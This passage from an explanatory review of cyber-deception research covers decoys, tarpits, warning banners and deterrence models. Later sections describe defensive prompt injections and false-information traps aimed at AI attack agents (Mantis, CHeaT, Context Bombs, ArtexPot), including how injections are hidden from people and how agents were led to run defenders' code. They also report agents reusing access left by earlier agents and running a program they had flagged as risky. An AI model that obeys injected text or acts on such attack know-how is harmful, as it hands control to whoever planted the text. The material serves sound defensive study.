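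The table shows how far the groups got with real machines. The exploit that testers used most, EternalBlue, attacks a flaw in Windows file sharing that the researchers had deliberately left open on several machines.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, false warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, true warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| EternalBlue attempts on real machines, per tester | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
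| Successful exploits of any kind reported, per tester | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue success messages on screen, per tester | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Testers who copied out valuable files | 9 (26%) | 4 (14%) | 4 (13%) | 2 (7%) |

Testers with decoys on their network made fewer EternalBlue attempts on real machines and reported fewer successful exploits, and both differences are statistically significant. They also sent 25 per cent less data to real machines. Six of the 60 testers with decoys copied out valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 without. File theft is the closest of these measures to what a defender cares about, but the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

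The success messages are weaker evidence than Ferguson-Walter suggests in the 2022 article, which reports a 65 per cent fall in successful uses of EternalBlue. In the 2021 paper, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues count 330 success messages from 62 testers without decoys and 200 from 58 testers with them. The rate per tester therefore fell by about 35 per cent, to 65 per cent of the rate without decoys, and the difference is not statistically significant. The share of testers who got EternalBlue to work at least once was 34 per cent without decoys and 29 per cent with them. Failed attempts per tester did double, from about 36 to 71.

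The reported share of commands wasted on decoys may be too high. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues counted 710 commands that contained a decoy's address, which they give as 52 per cent of all commands with an address in the groups with decoys. Half of the machines were decoys, so even 52 per cent would mean that testers treated decoys much like real machines, without being especially drawn to them. But the paper also reports that the average tester in these groups typed 22.8 commands aimed at real machines. That is about 1,370 commands for 60 testers, which would make the decoys' share 34 per cent. The lower figure fits the network traffic better, since 35 per cent of packets went to decoys.

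Some of the other reported differences may be due to chance, because Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups on many measures. They left out the non-significant results to save space and list about 20 that were significant or close to it, several only just. One p-value also looks like a misprint. Of the testers with neither decoys nor a warning, 53 per cent tried to use a stolen administrator's account, compared with 25 per cent of those with both. The paper gives p = 0.003 for this difference, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.03. The overall result is still believable because nearly every measure of progress against real machines points the same way.

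### What the warning added

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys work best when attackers know that deception may be present, contrary to a common view that decoys have to stay secret. Testers who faced decoys and were warned of possible deception made the fewest EternalBlue attempts on real machines and stole the fewest files. But most of this evidence compares them with testers who had neither decoys nor a warning, so it can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the decoys.

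The better comparison is between warned and unwarned testers who all faced decoys. Warned testers met their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes on average instead of 21. In Metasploit, a popular attack program, they targeted twice as many decoys (3.4 against 1.7). They also misidentified 45 per cent more machines, mostly by taking decoys for real ones. Many seem to have gone looking for the deception, and one wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

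Other results are harder to interpret. Only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warned testers had made less progress, but they may simply have been warier of the decoys. If more contact with decoys counts as wasted effort and less contact counts as slower progress, either result would support deception. The results on real machines were mixed for the defender. Warned testers made far fewer EternalBlue attempts than unwarned ones (0.87 against 2.90) but got slightly more success messages (3.7 against 3.2).

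The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a vague warning doesn't make decoys ineffective, but only weak evidence that it improves them. A detailed warning could well have a different effect, as the red team's fourth visit showed. Only one tester in the Tularosa Study correctly identified a decoy, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys.

Warning testers about decoys that didn't exist had no statistically significant effect. Some of them still blamed decoys, and one complained of a day spent "going down rabbit holes", but the group's EternalBlue attempts were almost identical to those of testers who had neither decoys nor a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect this was because the simulated network was too tidy. The red team's third visit, by contrast, was to a working network, where machines have odd faults that an anxious intruder can mistake for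 traps.

A smaller study did find an effect on planning. In *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’*, Reeves and Ashenden asked ten security professionals to plan a route through a map of a simulated network, then told them falsely that some points on it were decoys. Four could no longer name a route, and the other six tended to choose longer ones. The participants only planned their routes, so the study didn't test whether the new ones would work.

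### The Moonraker Study

The Tularosa decoys sat beside real machines without altering them. *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested a more intrusive method called host-based deception, in which a computer gives false responses to an intruder's commands. The researchers recruited 59 employees of an American technical company for what they described as an evaluation of a training course. Participants watched a 90-minute video on attack methods and then had two and a half hours to steal information from a small network of simulated industrial-control computers.

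The task had six steps. For 29 of the participants, a program called Moonraker interfered with the first five.

1. List the machines on the network. Moonraker added two decoys, one at the top of the list and one at the bottom.
2. Connect to a machine. If it was a decoy, Moonraker reported success although the connection had failed.
3. Copy a program to the machine. On a real machine, Moonraker's first response was to copy a different program under the same name.
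4. Schedule the program to run. Moonraker set it to start five minutes late.
5. Copy the program's output back. Moonraker corrupted the file, and the participant had to notice this and try again.
6. Send the result to a designated server. Moonraker did nothing here.

Of the 30 participants in the control group, 63 per cent completed the task, compared with about 31 per cent in the deception group (9 of 29, going by the number of finishers in the timing comparison). The difference is statistically significant. Another seven people in the deception group got through the sixth step without completing the task, and may have thought they had succeeded.

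Participants who finished took an average of 106 minutes with deception and 76 without, after Shade and colleagues subtracted the five-minute delay built into the fourth step. The fastest took 64 minutes with deception and 20 without. The averages probably understate how much deception slowed participants, because they leave out those who ran out of time, and more people did so in the deception group. Shade and colleagues also report that 67 per cent of the control group's task commands succeeded, against 55 per cent with deception, but the test statistic they give for this difference is too small to be significant.

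Participants in the deception group spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines. The decoys' positions on the list contributed to this, since 97 per cent of all participants began with the first or last machine. Only 41 per cent of the deception group said afterwards that they thought the system had tried to deceive them.

About 73 per cent of the participants had no red-team experience, and more than a third of the control group failed even though they faced no deception. Shade and colleagues found no significant link between experience and success, but concluded that future studies should use experts. They also banned or disabled several standard Windows tools that Moonraker could not intercept. An intruder who brought other software could have avoided the false responses.

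Moonraker also tampered with commands on real machines, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from decoys. They also can't show whether the deception mattered, because swapped programs and corrupted files delay people even if they suspect nothing. A control group whose commands openly failed just as often would have separated deception from ordinary obstruction. Still, the study measured delay directly, which the Tularosa Study mostly did not.

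### From a test network to a working one

The detection result looks like the strongest, but it mostly confirms that testers scan before they attack. Every tester in the Tularosa Study who had decoys on the network set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. But a single packet was enough to raise an alert, so a tester could set one off just by scanning the network, which sends packets to all 50 decoys.

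The first decoy alert came after 12 minutes on average for warned testers and 21 for unwarned ones. Testers first aimed Metasploit at a real machine after 175 minutes if they had received a warning (true or false) and after 129 if they had not. A defender who responded to the first alert might therefore have had about two hours to act. The experiment had no defenders because, Ferguson-Walter explains, throwing testers off the network would have ended data collection from them, and human defenders would have added differences between sessions that were hard to untangle.

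The network also had no ordinary users, so the study could not measure false alarms. Ferguson-Walter expects honest contact with decoys to be rare and easy to recognise, such as an employee who mistypes an address once and doesn't try a list of passwords. That seems right for login alerts but less convincing for touch alerts, because the firm's own software for finding unpatched machines may scan every address each night. If the firm exempts that software, an intruder who takes over the computer running it can scan the decoys unnoticed.

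The experiment cannot separate how much the decoys delayed and diverted attackers through deception from how much they did so by adding machines. Testers with decoys faced 100 targets, and those without faced 50. Fifty extra real machines with no weaknesses might have slowed the testers just as much. The researchers had considered replacing 25 real machines with decoys, which would have kept the total at 50. They added decoys instead because organisations use them that way and because every tester would then face the same real machines.

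*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) tested human attackers on a simulated network of 40 machines, 20 of which were honeypots. The researchers kept the number of machines fixed and varied how much they disguised the honeypots and the real machines. Attackers launched more exploits at honeypots when the honeypots were disguised. Appearance therefore seems to matter as well as number, at least in a simulation.

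The distinction may not matter to a defender at first, since decoys are a cheap way to add machines, but it matters more as the intruder gets more time. If decoys take up a share s of an intruder's effort, work on the real machines takes 1/(1 − s) times as long. A six-day job would take a little over nine days with s at 35 per cent, as in the Tularosa network traffic, and twelve and a half days with s at 52 per cent. Both figures assume that the intruder never learns to skip the decoys, which is doubtful when every exploit against a low-interaction decoy fails. The testers worked alone and had one day on this network, but more than half said that their jobs usually last a week or more, and over 70 per cent normally work in teams, where someone might notice the pattern sooner.

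The Tularosa Study is therefore good evidence that a grid diverts some of an intruder's effort on the first day, and weaker evidence that it keeps real machines safe. The Moonraker Study supports the claim that deception delays attackers over a couple of hours, but its method went well beyond adding decoys. Higher-quality decoys might do better than those in the Tularosa Study, as Ferguson-Walter and colleagues believe, but the team didn't test any. Ferguson-Walter and Shade co-wrote all three NSA-linked studies. They had no product to sell, but no other team has yet repeated the Tularosa Study with more time and live defenders.

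None of these experiments could test deterrence, because the participants could not choose another victim and nothing happened to them if they set off an alarm. The lack of risk may also have made them noisier than criminals would be, and so easier to detect. A criminal who ran into a decoy might give up, or might stay and work more quietly, as the red team did on its fourth visit.

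## Tarpits and other ways of wasting an attacker's time

An intruder who scans a network loses a little time on each decoy in a grid. A tarpit can waste minutes per address by accepting the intruder's connection and then making it useless.

### LaBrea

In the summer of 2001, the Code Red worm, a program that copied itself from one Windows web server to the next, was constantly scanning the internet for new victims. Liston recalls in *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea* that he wanted to stop it but found that most of the available methods were illegal. Slowing it down looked easier. His network used only 20 to 30 per cent of its addresses, so nobody had a legitimate reason to contact the rest, and a program could safely interfere with any traffic that arrived there. In August, Liston announced LaBrea in *New tool* as a way to fight back "ethically".

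LaBrea runs on one computer and works as follows.

1. A scanner sends a packet to an address that no machine uses. The router asks the local network which machine has that address, and nobody replies.
2. LaBrea sees the unanswered requests. After three seconds, by default, it replies with an invented hardware address, and the router starts sending it the scanner's packets.
3. The scanner asks to open a connection and LaBrea accepts. Every acceptance states how much data the receiver has room for, and LaBrea gives a figure of 10 bytes, where a real machine nearly always offers more than 500.
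4. The scanner's computer now counts the connection as open and tries to send its request. In the basic mode LaBrea ignores everything from here on, and the scanner's computer keeps resending until it gives up.
5. In "persist" mode LaBrea replies that it has no room for data at the moment. The scanner's computer waits, asks again from time to time, and gets the same reply.

The trick relies on a feature of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, that lets a slow receiver pause a fast sender. It also takes very few of the defender's resources, because LaBrea keeps no record of individual connections, while the scanner's computer has to track each one. LaBrea also ignores the scanner's attempts to close the connection normally. Persist mode does use some bandwidth, so the user sets a limit, and LaBrea stops capturing new connections when usage gets close to it.

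### How much time a tarpit costs

If a scanner tries N tarpitted addresses, spends T seconds stuck on each and can keep c connections open at once, the scan takes about N·T/c seconds. Scanning 10,000 addresses at 60 seconds each takes about seven days with one connection, but only ten minutes with 1,000 parallel connections.

| Time stuck per address | One connection | 1,000 connections |
|---|---|---|
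| 5 seconds | 14 hours | 50 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 1 minute 41 seconds | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 24 minutes | 167 days | 4 hours |

The lower two rows use times from practice. In an early ten-minute sample, LaBrea held 54 connections, all apparently from Code Red, for an average of 1 minute 41 seconds. Windows NT, which the worm's victims ran, gave up on dead connections fairly quickly, while Linux computers can take 12 to 24 minutes. According to the manual, *LaBrea*, a connection in persist mode never times out, but *Uncovering Network Tarpits with Degreaser* (Alt, Beverly and Dainotti, 2014) notes that most operating systems eventually end it.

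The attacker controls both T and c. A scanner's author can set a five-second limit, open more connections, or bypass the operating system's connection handling by sending hand-made packets and recording the replies. The last method leaves no open connection for LaBrea to hold. LaBrea worked well against Code Red because the worm's author had not planned for it.

Tarpits also do little to slow scanning across the whole internet unless they are very common. Alt and colleagues found about 215,000 tarpitted addresses in 2014, among roughly 3.7 billion that were reachable. A scanner that picks addresses at random would hit one about once in 17,000 tries. Even if each hit delayed the scanner by 24 minutes, the average try would take less than a tenth of a second longer. The effect is much larger for an attacker who works through one organisation's addresses in order, as an intruder inside the engineering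 firm would.

### Recognising a tarpit

Alt and colleagues wrote Degreaser, a program that identifies a tarpit from a handful of packets. It first checks how much data the machine offers to accept. In traffic samples from an internet exchange and a university department, about 99.7 per cent of connections began with an offer of more than 512 bytes, so Degreaser treats anything under 20 as suspicious. It then checks for TCP options, extra settings that real operating systems almost always include in their replies and that LaBrea leaves out. It uses a few more packets to distinguish LaBrea from similar programs and from real machines that are busy.

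In May 2014 the researchers used Degreaser to probe about 20 million addresses, at least one in every block of 256 on the public internet. They found 107 tarpitted networks in 29 countries, about half of them at universities. Degreaser made no mistakes in the laboratory, but its accuracy on the internet is harder to judge because only one of the network owners the researchers contacted confirmed running LaBrea.

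A tarpit can easily add the missing TCP options, but its tiny receive window is harder to disguise because that window is what slows the attacker. Alt and colleagues suggest starting with a normal window and shrinking it over several packets. The tarpit then has to remember each connection, so it loses some of its resource advantage. A later tarpit along these lines evaded Degreaser's checks but held connections less firmly than LaBrea in persist mode.

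The survey also found that tarpits can harm honest users. Public censuses of the internet had counted tarpitted networks as full of working machines, and officials use these censuses to decide how to allocate addresses.

### Mazes for web crawlers

Companies that train language models collect text with crawlers, programs that fetch a web page, follow its links and repeat. Many site owners complain that these crawlers ignore robots.txt, the file that lists which pages on a site crawlers should leave alone. In January 2025 a pseudonymous developer released Nepenthes, a free tarpit for such crawlers. When a crawler requests a page, Nepenthes generates one with links to more pages, which are also generated only when requested. The same address always produces the same page, so the pages look like ordinary files. Nepenthes sends each page slowly, and the site owner can fill the pages with statistically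 generated nonsense in the hope of spoiling the training data that the crawler collects.

Cloudflare, which sells website protection, launched AI Labyrinth two months later. It adds hidden links to a customer's pages when it suspects the visitor is a misbehaving bot. The links lead to AI-written pages of accurate but irrelevant science, which Cloudflare generates in advance and stores. A person can't see the links and is unlikely to read several such pages in a row, so a visitor who goes four links deep is almost certainly a bot. Cloudflare uses these visits to recognise the same bot on other customers' sites. The labyrinth is therefore a honeypot as well as a tarpit, and it may be more useful for detecting bots than for wasting their time.

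There is little evidence that either product costs crawler companies much. The developer of Nepenthes said it had trapped all the major crawlers and only OpenAI's had escaped, but a crawler's visits to a maze don't show how much its owner lost. A large crawler works on many thousands of sites at once, so it can fetch pages elsewhere while it waits for a slow reply. It can also escape the maze with a simple limit on pages per site, such as 10,000.

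Every page a tarpit serves also uses the site's own resources. The Nepenthes documentation warns that the program puts a constant load on the processor. It also warns that a site using Nepenthes will probably disappear from search results, because the program can't distinguish a search engine's crawler from one that gathers training data. An owner can reduce that risk by listing the maze in robots.txt, which keeps out crawlers that obey the file. Cloudflare marks its links so that search engines should ignore them.

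### Mantis

An AI attacker is vulnerable in a way that a scanner is not, because it decides what to do next by reading the target's replies. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a program that exploits this by running decoy services that look easy to break into. Once an attacker has broken into one, which is good evidence of bad intent, Mantis adds a prompt injection to the decoy's reply. Formatting codes hide the injection from a person at a terminal, but the language model still receives it.

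The injection tries either to send the agent into an endless fake file system, in which each folder contains more folders with tempting names, or to get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer.

The researchers tested three attack agents from 2023 and 2024, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice machines rated "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents captured the machine's secret in 60 to 100 per cent of runs. With Mantis, they did so in under 3 per cent, and Mantis had its intended effect in about 95 per cent. Most of the times Mantis failed, the agent had failed to break into the decoy and turned to the real weakness instead.

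Using easy machines was sensible, because a good attacker can compromise one before it reaches a decoy. But the experiment had no condition with decoys and no injection, so some of the fall in the attackers' success could come simply from picking the wrong service first. The models are also more than two years old, and developers have since done a lot of work to make models resist injected text.

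The endless file system costs the attacker money as well as time. Agents that entered it went deeper and never turned back, even when a single folder listed thousands of others, which would have made any person suspicious. Each listing goes into the model's input, and many agents resend their whole history at every step. If each step adds L tokens and the agent keeps them all, n steps use about L·n²/2 input tokens. At 10,000 tokens a step, 50 steps use nearly 13 million tokens, which would cost about $25 at a hypothetical price of $2 per million. If the agent kept only its last five results, the cost would be about $5.

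Pasquini and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured costs. The attacker's bill was highest for the agent that put recent results back into each prompt and lowest for one that cut off long input. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the bill with a few lines of code, and $25 is a small expense for someone who expects a ransom.

### CHeaT

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) relies mainly on false information and much less on injected commands. Its free program, CHeaT, plants misleading text in places such as log files, web page comments and file names. The paper's 15 techniques include false version numbers, trails of clues that lead away from valuable machines, files that refer to each other in a circle, and long lists of nonexistent weaknesses.

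The main test used 11 practice machines and the agent PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o. The agent attacked each machine three times without the defence and three times with ten planted items. It never found a way in when the defence was in place.

The researchers describe this as protecting all 11 machines. That is true, but the agent never got into four of them even without the defence, so the evidence of protection comes from the other seven. The researchers scored each stage of the attack separately. Without the defence, the agent found a way in during 19 of 33 runs and exploited it in 14. The effect is still large, but it is weaker evidence of protection against a stronger attacker, because the agent's failures on undefended machines included simple errors in typing commands.

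Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also measured delay in smaller experiments. They lured the agent into listing more than 2,000 files, and because it kept the list in its history, every later step took 60 times as long. The agent also followed a chain of 250 nested folders to the end in all 20 trials. In another experiment, they gave agents a task list with one obviously valuable item, a working login, and added worthless tasks around it. As the number of worthless tasks rose to about 60, the agents' rate of choosing the right task fell from 100 per cent to around 20 per cent.

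Individual techniques succeeded in an average of 55 to 68 per cent of tests, depending on the model. But a test of false information counted as a success if the agent copied the falsehood into its notes, even if it did not act on it, so the figures for whole attacks are better evidence.

The researchers then told the attacker about the defence in advance. Some versions of the agent avoided nearly every trap but also rejected most harmless information, so they could not attack anything. The most balanced version, which combined several detectors, fell for 14 per cent of traps and wrongly rejected 25 per cent of harmless items. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that such an agent has a 78 per cent chance of falling for at least one of ten traps (1 − 0.858¹⁰). This assumes that the traps are independent, which seems doubtful because an agent that recognises one false log entry will probably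 recognise the next.

### Context Bombs

The vendor Tracebit has tested traps on much newer models. Its first version, from August 2026, was a short text inside a fake secret on Amazon's cloud. The text asks for something the attacker's model has been trained to refuse, so the model stops work. According to Tracebit's *Context bombs*, a single trap reduced complete takeovers of a cloud account from 36 per cent of runs to 1 per cent, across five models and 152 runs. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the five, took over the account in 93 per cent of runs without the trap and in none with it.

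This stops an attacker more than it delays one. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that it works only on models with guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Attackers can run models on their own computers with the guardrails removed, and Schneier expects more of them to do so.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, published in October 2026, covers nine techniques and seven models. These traps depend less on refusal than Tracebit's earlier ones. One technique gives the agent encrypted files that take real work to crack. Another is a recovery service that makes the agent wait and retry. A third is a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys so that a cautious attacker avoids them.

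Tracebit runs these tests in a copy of a company's cloud account with around 300 resources, ten times for each technique and model. Without deception, an agent needs about 15 to 20 minutes to take over everything. A fair test was difficult to build because agents in earlier versions noticed that the cloud was fake, found access left behind by previous agents, and completed attacks that the scoring program missed.

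With all nine traps in place, the seven models completed fewer objectives per run on average, and each objective cost more money. OpenAI's Astra ran for nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives, so its running time per objective rose about 18-fold. This is the clearest measurement so far of traps wasting a strong AI attacker's time. However, the runs had a two-hour limit, and the running time includes anything Astra did after reaching an objective.

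The fake report had mixed results. Four models, including a version of GPT-5.6 made for security work, reached objectives in fewer of their runs, and some agents believed the warnings and stopped early. Astra, however, reached its objectives sooner with the report, and may have used the list of things to avoid to learn what existed. Tracebit also warns that average times to the first objective cover only the runs that reached one. A trap that stops the slower runs altogether can therefore make the agents look faster on average.

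In one run, the model GLM went through hundreds of pages from a decoy service, all built from the same six fragments, before it recognised that the service was effectively endless. Even after recognising a trap, an agent can lose a good deal of time before leaving it.

Tracebit sells this technology and chose the environment, the traps and the measures. To its credit, it published the result for Astra that went against it.

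### Running code on the attacker's machine

ARTEX is a free attack program in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in. Its developer published it in July 2026, and criminals and state-backed groups soon began using it. 葉 (2026) reports in *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者* that the developer deleted the project at the end of October, but many copies remain in use. In late November, the security firm NebuSec released *ArtexPot*, a set of seven honeypots that attack ARTEX in return.

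*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) explains that each trap offers something the agent is looking for, such as a password or a backup, in a form that runs NebuSec's code when the agent handles it normally. The traps do not address the language model. Some exploit a flaw in a tool that the agent uses, and some are data files that can contain a program. Others put a working password behind a helper program that the agent has to run, and the agent noted the risk but ran the program anyway.

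NebuSec tested six of the traps against ARTEX 0.3.15 with two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, three times each. NebuSec's code ran inside the agent's container, the walled-off area where the agent works, in 33 of 36 runs, mostly in under three minutes. A seventh trap, which NebuSec designed after seeing those results, worked in all 8 runs. NebuSec counted a run as a success only if four further pieces of its code worked, so the successes were more than brief contacts.

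The container held the operator's passwords and the key to the operator's paid AI service. This is a design mistake in ARTEX, and a more careful operator would give each task a disposable container with no secrets in it. Pasquini and colleagues warned in 2024 that skilled attackers would do this. NebuSec's decision to publish may also help ARTEX users fix the problem. According to 葉, NebuSec's spokesperson responded that secrecy is not a lasting defence.

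NebuSec also tried direct prompt injection, which failed in all 8 attempts. That is a small sample, and a method that works 30 per cent of the time would still fail eight times in a row about one time in 17. The Danish firm Baldur had more success, as *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now* (Landymore, 2026) describes. Its researchers first gave ARTEX a web address that led back to ARTEX's own computer, and the agent used its tokens to attack itself. They then used hidden text to lure it towards a program of theirs. ARTEX treated the program as a possible trap and did not run it. When the researchers made the program tedious to inspect, ARTEX ran it without inspecting it.

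### Injected text, false facts and honest readers

These experiments suggest that false information will last longer as a defence than injected commands. Developers train models to ignore instructions in material they read, because criminals can use such instructions to hijack legitimate agents. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that phrasing a trap as an injected command usually made it less effective, since the model noticed the manipulation. Attackers have no comparable way to filter out lies, because a false version number looks just like a true one and an agent has to rely on some of what it reads to carry out an attack.

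The drawback is that legitimate users see the false content too. The engineering firm's staff might waste a morning on a fake security report. Its own AI agents are at even greater risk. The one that tidies the finance folder would open a Context Bomb and stop work, and it would follow an endless set of folders as far as an attacker's agent does. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues recommend putting false content where people rarely look, such as in page comments and unused settings, but agents read those too. Mantis avoids most of the problem by showing its text only to someone who has already broken into a decoy.

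### The law on striking back

Putting false text on one's own machines carries fairly low legal risk, but running code on someone else's computer can be a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally damage one without authorisation by knowingly sending it code. Neither this law nor Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes an exception for victims of an attack. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2017, and again in 2019, would have allowed limited countermeasures outside the defender's own network, but it did not become law.

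The legality of ArtexPot is less clear. The defender only leaves a file on its own machine, and the attacker's agent fetches and runs it, so the defender might argue that the attacker is responsible for what the agent does. But the defender wrote the code, intended it to run on someone else's machine and knew that the owner had not agreed, which is close to what the American law describes. NebuSec warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions, and it set up its public honeypot to collect basic information and then disconnect.

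There is also the practical objection that the machine at the other end may belong to another victim, since attackers often work from computers they have taken over or rented under a false name. The visitor might also be a tester the firm hired. A defender who only wants to know whether an agent is present can use an ordinary alarm, which carries none of these risks.

### When delay is worth having

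Slowing an attacker can help even if nobody is watching. LaBrea tied up infected machines that would otherwise have spent the time attacking other people's networks, and a trap that makes attacks more expensive may deter someone who attacks thousands of firms for a small return from each. Neither effect helps the engineering firm much if the intruder is willing to wait. The firm benefits from an extra hour only if a person or an automated system responds during it.

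AI agents can now carry out attacks in minutes. In Tracebit's tests, an agent took its first critical action after 14 minutes on average, which left defenders about 8 minutes to respond. 葉 mentions that Microsoft observed a malicious agent go from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data from a cloud vault in 5 minutes. An alert from one of Thinkst's free cloud keys can take up to 30 minutes to arrive, so it may come too late even for a team that reacts at once.

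Suppose the firm's on-call engineer needs 30 minutes to wake up, read the alert and shut off the stolen account. Eight minutes is not enough, but a trap that stretches it fourfold, to 32 minutes, gives the engineer just enough time. If a program shuts off the account as soon as an alarm arrives, the trap only has to cover the delay in the alarm. If nobody reads alerts until Monday morning, even a ninefold delay would not help. Grafana Labs learned of its 2026 intrusion 43 hours after the copying began, and no trap in these experiments has come close to holding an attacker that long.

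The firm should therefore spend first on a fast alarm and an automatic response. A tarpit is worth adding when tests show that the response is still a few minutes too slow.

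## What attackers do when they suspect decoys

An intruder who suspects that some machines are fake may decide that the network isn't worth the risk and leave, which is called deterrence. Or the intruder may look for signs that distinguish decoys from real machines and attack only the real ones, which is called evasion. If the engineering firm's staff assume they're safe because no decoy has raised an alert, evasion could leave the firm worse off than if it had no decoys.

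### When an attack is worth the risk

Suppose an intruder is considering one machine and puts the probability that it is a decoy at p. Breaking into a real machine is worth G to the intruder. Attacking a decoy brings a loss of L, because the firm catches the intruder, and every attempt costs c in time and money. Attacking is better than leaving if

(1 − p)G > pL + c

or, after rearranging, if p is below (G − c)/(G + L).

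The table applies this to three invented attackers, all with G = 100 and c = 10. The last column gives the number of decoys the firm would need alongside its 22 real machines to make leaving the better choice for an attacker who can't tell the decoys from the real machines.

| Attacker | L | Attack if p is below | Decoys needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who would lose a hard-won foothold | 50 | 0.6 | 33 |
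| Outsider with disposable identities | 0 | 0.9 | 198 |
| Insider who would lose a job | 1,000 | 0.08 | 2 |

The firm's 22 decoys give p = 0.5, which should deter the insider but not the two outsiders. Someone who has bought hundreds of stolen logins loses little if the firm shuts one off. A bigger prize also weakens deterrence. If the prize, G, is 1,000 instead of 100, the first outsider should attack unless p is above 0.94.

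The economist Gary Becker similarly described crime in 1968 as a weighing of costs and benefits. In a review of that tradition, Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, cite research suggesting that hackers have little fear of the law because they know the police rarely catch them. That would put L close to zero for many outsiders. But besides losing an identity, an attacker who targets a honeypot can give away a valuable secret technique, as Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models. The possibility of honeypots therefore encourages attackers to check a target first and to try less valuable, known methods, which slows them down.

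### Warning banners

A threat is an easy way to raise an attacker's estimate of L. Maimon, Alper and colleagues tested one in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), using honeypots at an American university that strangers broke into by guessing passwords. After the break-in, about half of the machines displayed a banner warning that unauthorised use could bring criminal penalties, that the owner monitored the system and that the police might receive the evidence.

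The researchers recorded 1,058 visits to 86 machines in a first experiment and 3,768 visits to 502 machines in a second. The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave at once or return less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders change their behaviour to reduce the risk, as opposed to absolute deterrence, in which they stop altogether.

Later evidence for the banner was weaker. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a shorter message on 660 compromised machines. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's review of crime-prevention programmes, the message had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands during their first visit or came back. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa et al.) found that a banner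 reduced harmful commands among intruders without administrator rights, but they accounted for only a quarter of the visits, and the banner had no significant effect overall. That experiment had 502 machines, the same number as the second experiment by Maimon and colleagues, so it probably reused the same data and isn't an independent test.

Howell and colleagues looked for subtler changes in 478 attacks on honeypots at a Chinese university. They expected intruders threatened by a banner to check their surroundings sooner, for example by listing who else was logged in. Such a command came first for 61 per cent of intruders who saw no banner and for 56 to 62 per cent of those who saw one of three messages. Only one of 36 comparisons was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The researchers suggest that some intruders may have been unable to read the banners.

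Other researchers repeated the original experiment for a year on the same university network, adding a group of machines that displayed nonsense text as long as the warning. The warning didn't shorten visits, and most visitors never asked for an interactive command line, which suggests that they were scripts. Another year-long experiment required visitors to solve a puzzle that programs fail, and found far fewer human visitors than earlier researchers had assumed.

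CrimeSolutions rates warning banners "Ineffective", which seems right for the visitors these honeypots attracted. But a threat can't deter a script, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a human criminal would respond.

### Giving up or moving on

An attacker who leaves may attack someone else. *Picky Attackers*, another honeypot experiment, found that attackers tried very few passwords before moving to the next target. Banners may also send attackers elsewhere. *Does the Presence of Honest Users Affect Intruder Behavior?*, a research project summary from CPS-VO, mentions earlier evidence that a banner influences which computer attackers choose for preparing an attack but makes no difference when they launch one.

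In the inequality above, leaving is worth nothing to the attacker. If the attacker could make a profit of V from another victim, attacking the firm makes sense only if (1 − p)G − pL − c is greater than V. With V = 30, the first outsider's threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the firm's 22 decoys would be enough to send that attacker elsewhere. Attackers with many possible victims are therefore easier to divert to another target than to deter from attacking at all.

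A firm that uses decoys benefits equally whether the attacker gives up or moves on to another victim. A government agency that recommends decoys to everyone should care which happens, although widespread decoys would also reduce V, the value to the attacker of moving on, by making every other victim riskier. None of the honeypot experiments could show whether attackers gave up or moved on. If an intruder wants something that only one organisation has, such as the weights of an unreleased model, V is close to zero because no other victim has it.

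### Making real machines look like decoys

If attackers avoid decoys, a defender might protect real machines by making them look fake. Some malware already stops or behaves harmlessly on machines that resemble the systems researchers use to analyse it. It checks for signs such as very little memory, no trace of recent use, and hardware simulated by software, as in a virtual machine.

Making ordinary computers look like virtual machines would probably stop only a small share of malware. When researchers ran 6,222 samples in 2008, 95.3 per cent behaved the same in a virtual machine as on ordinary hardware. Many firms now run their real servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would miss valuable targets.

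*Decoys in Cybersecurity* tested the idea on 48 people with some knowledge of security, who had an hour to steal files from a simulated network. They earned 100 points for each file from a real machine and lost 100 for each file from a honeypot. One group faced honeypots with typical giveaways, such as an outdated operating system, few running programs and weaknesses that were always exploitable. A second group faced honeypots disguised as real machines. For a third, the researchers also gave the real machines some of the giveaways, which is called two-sided deception.

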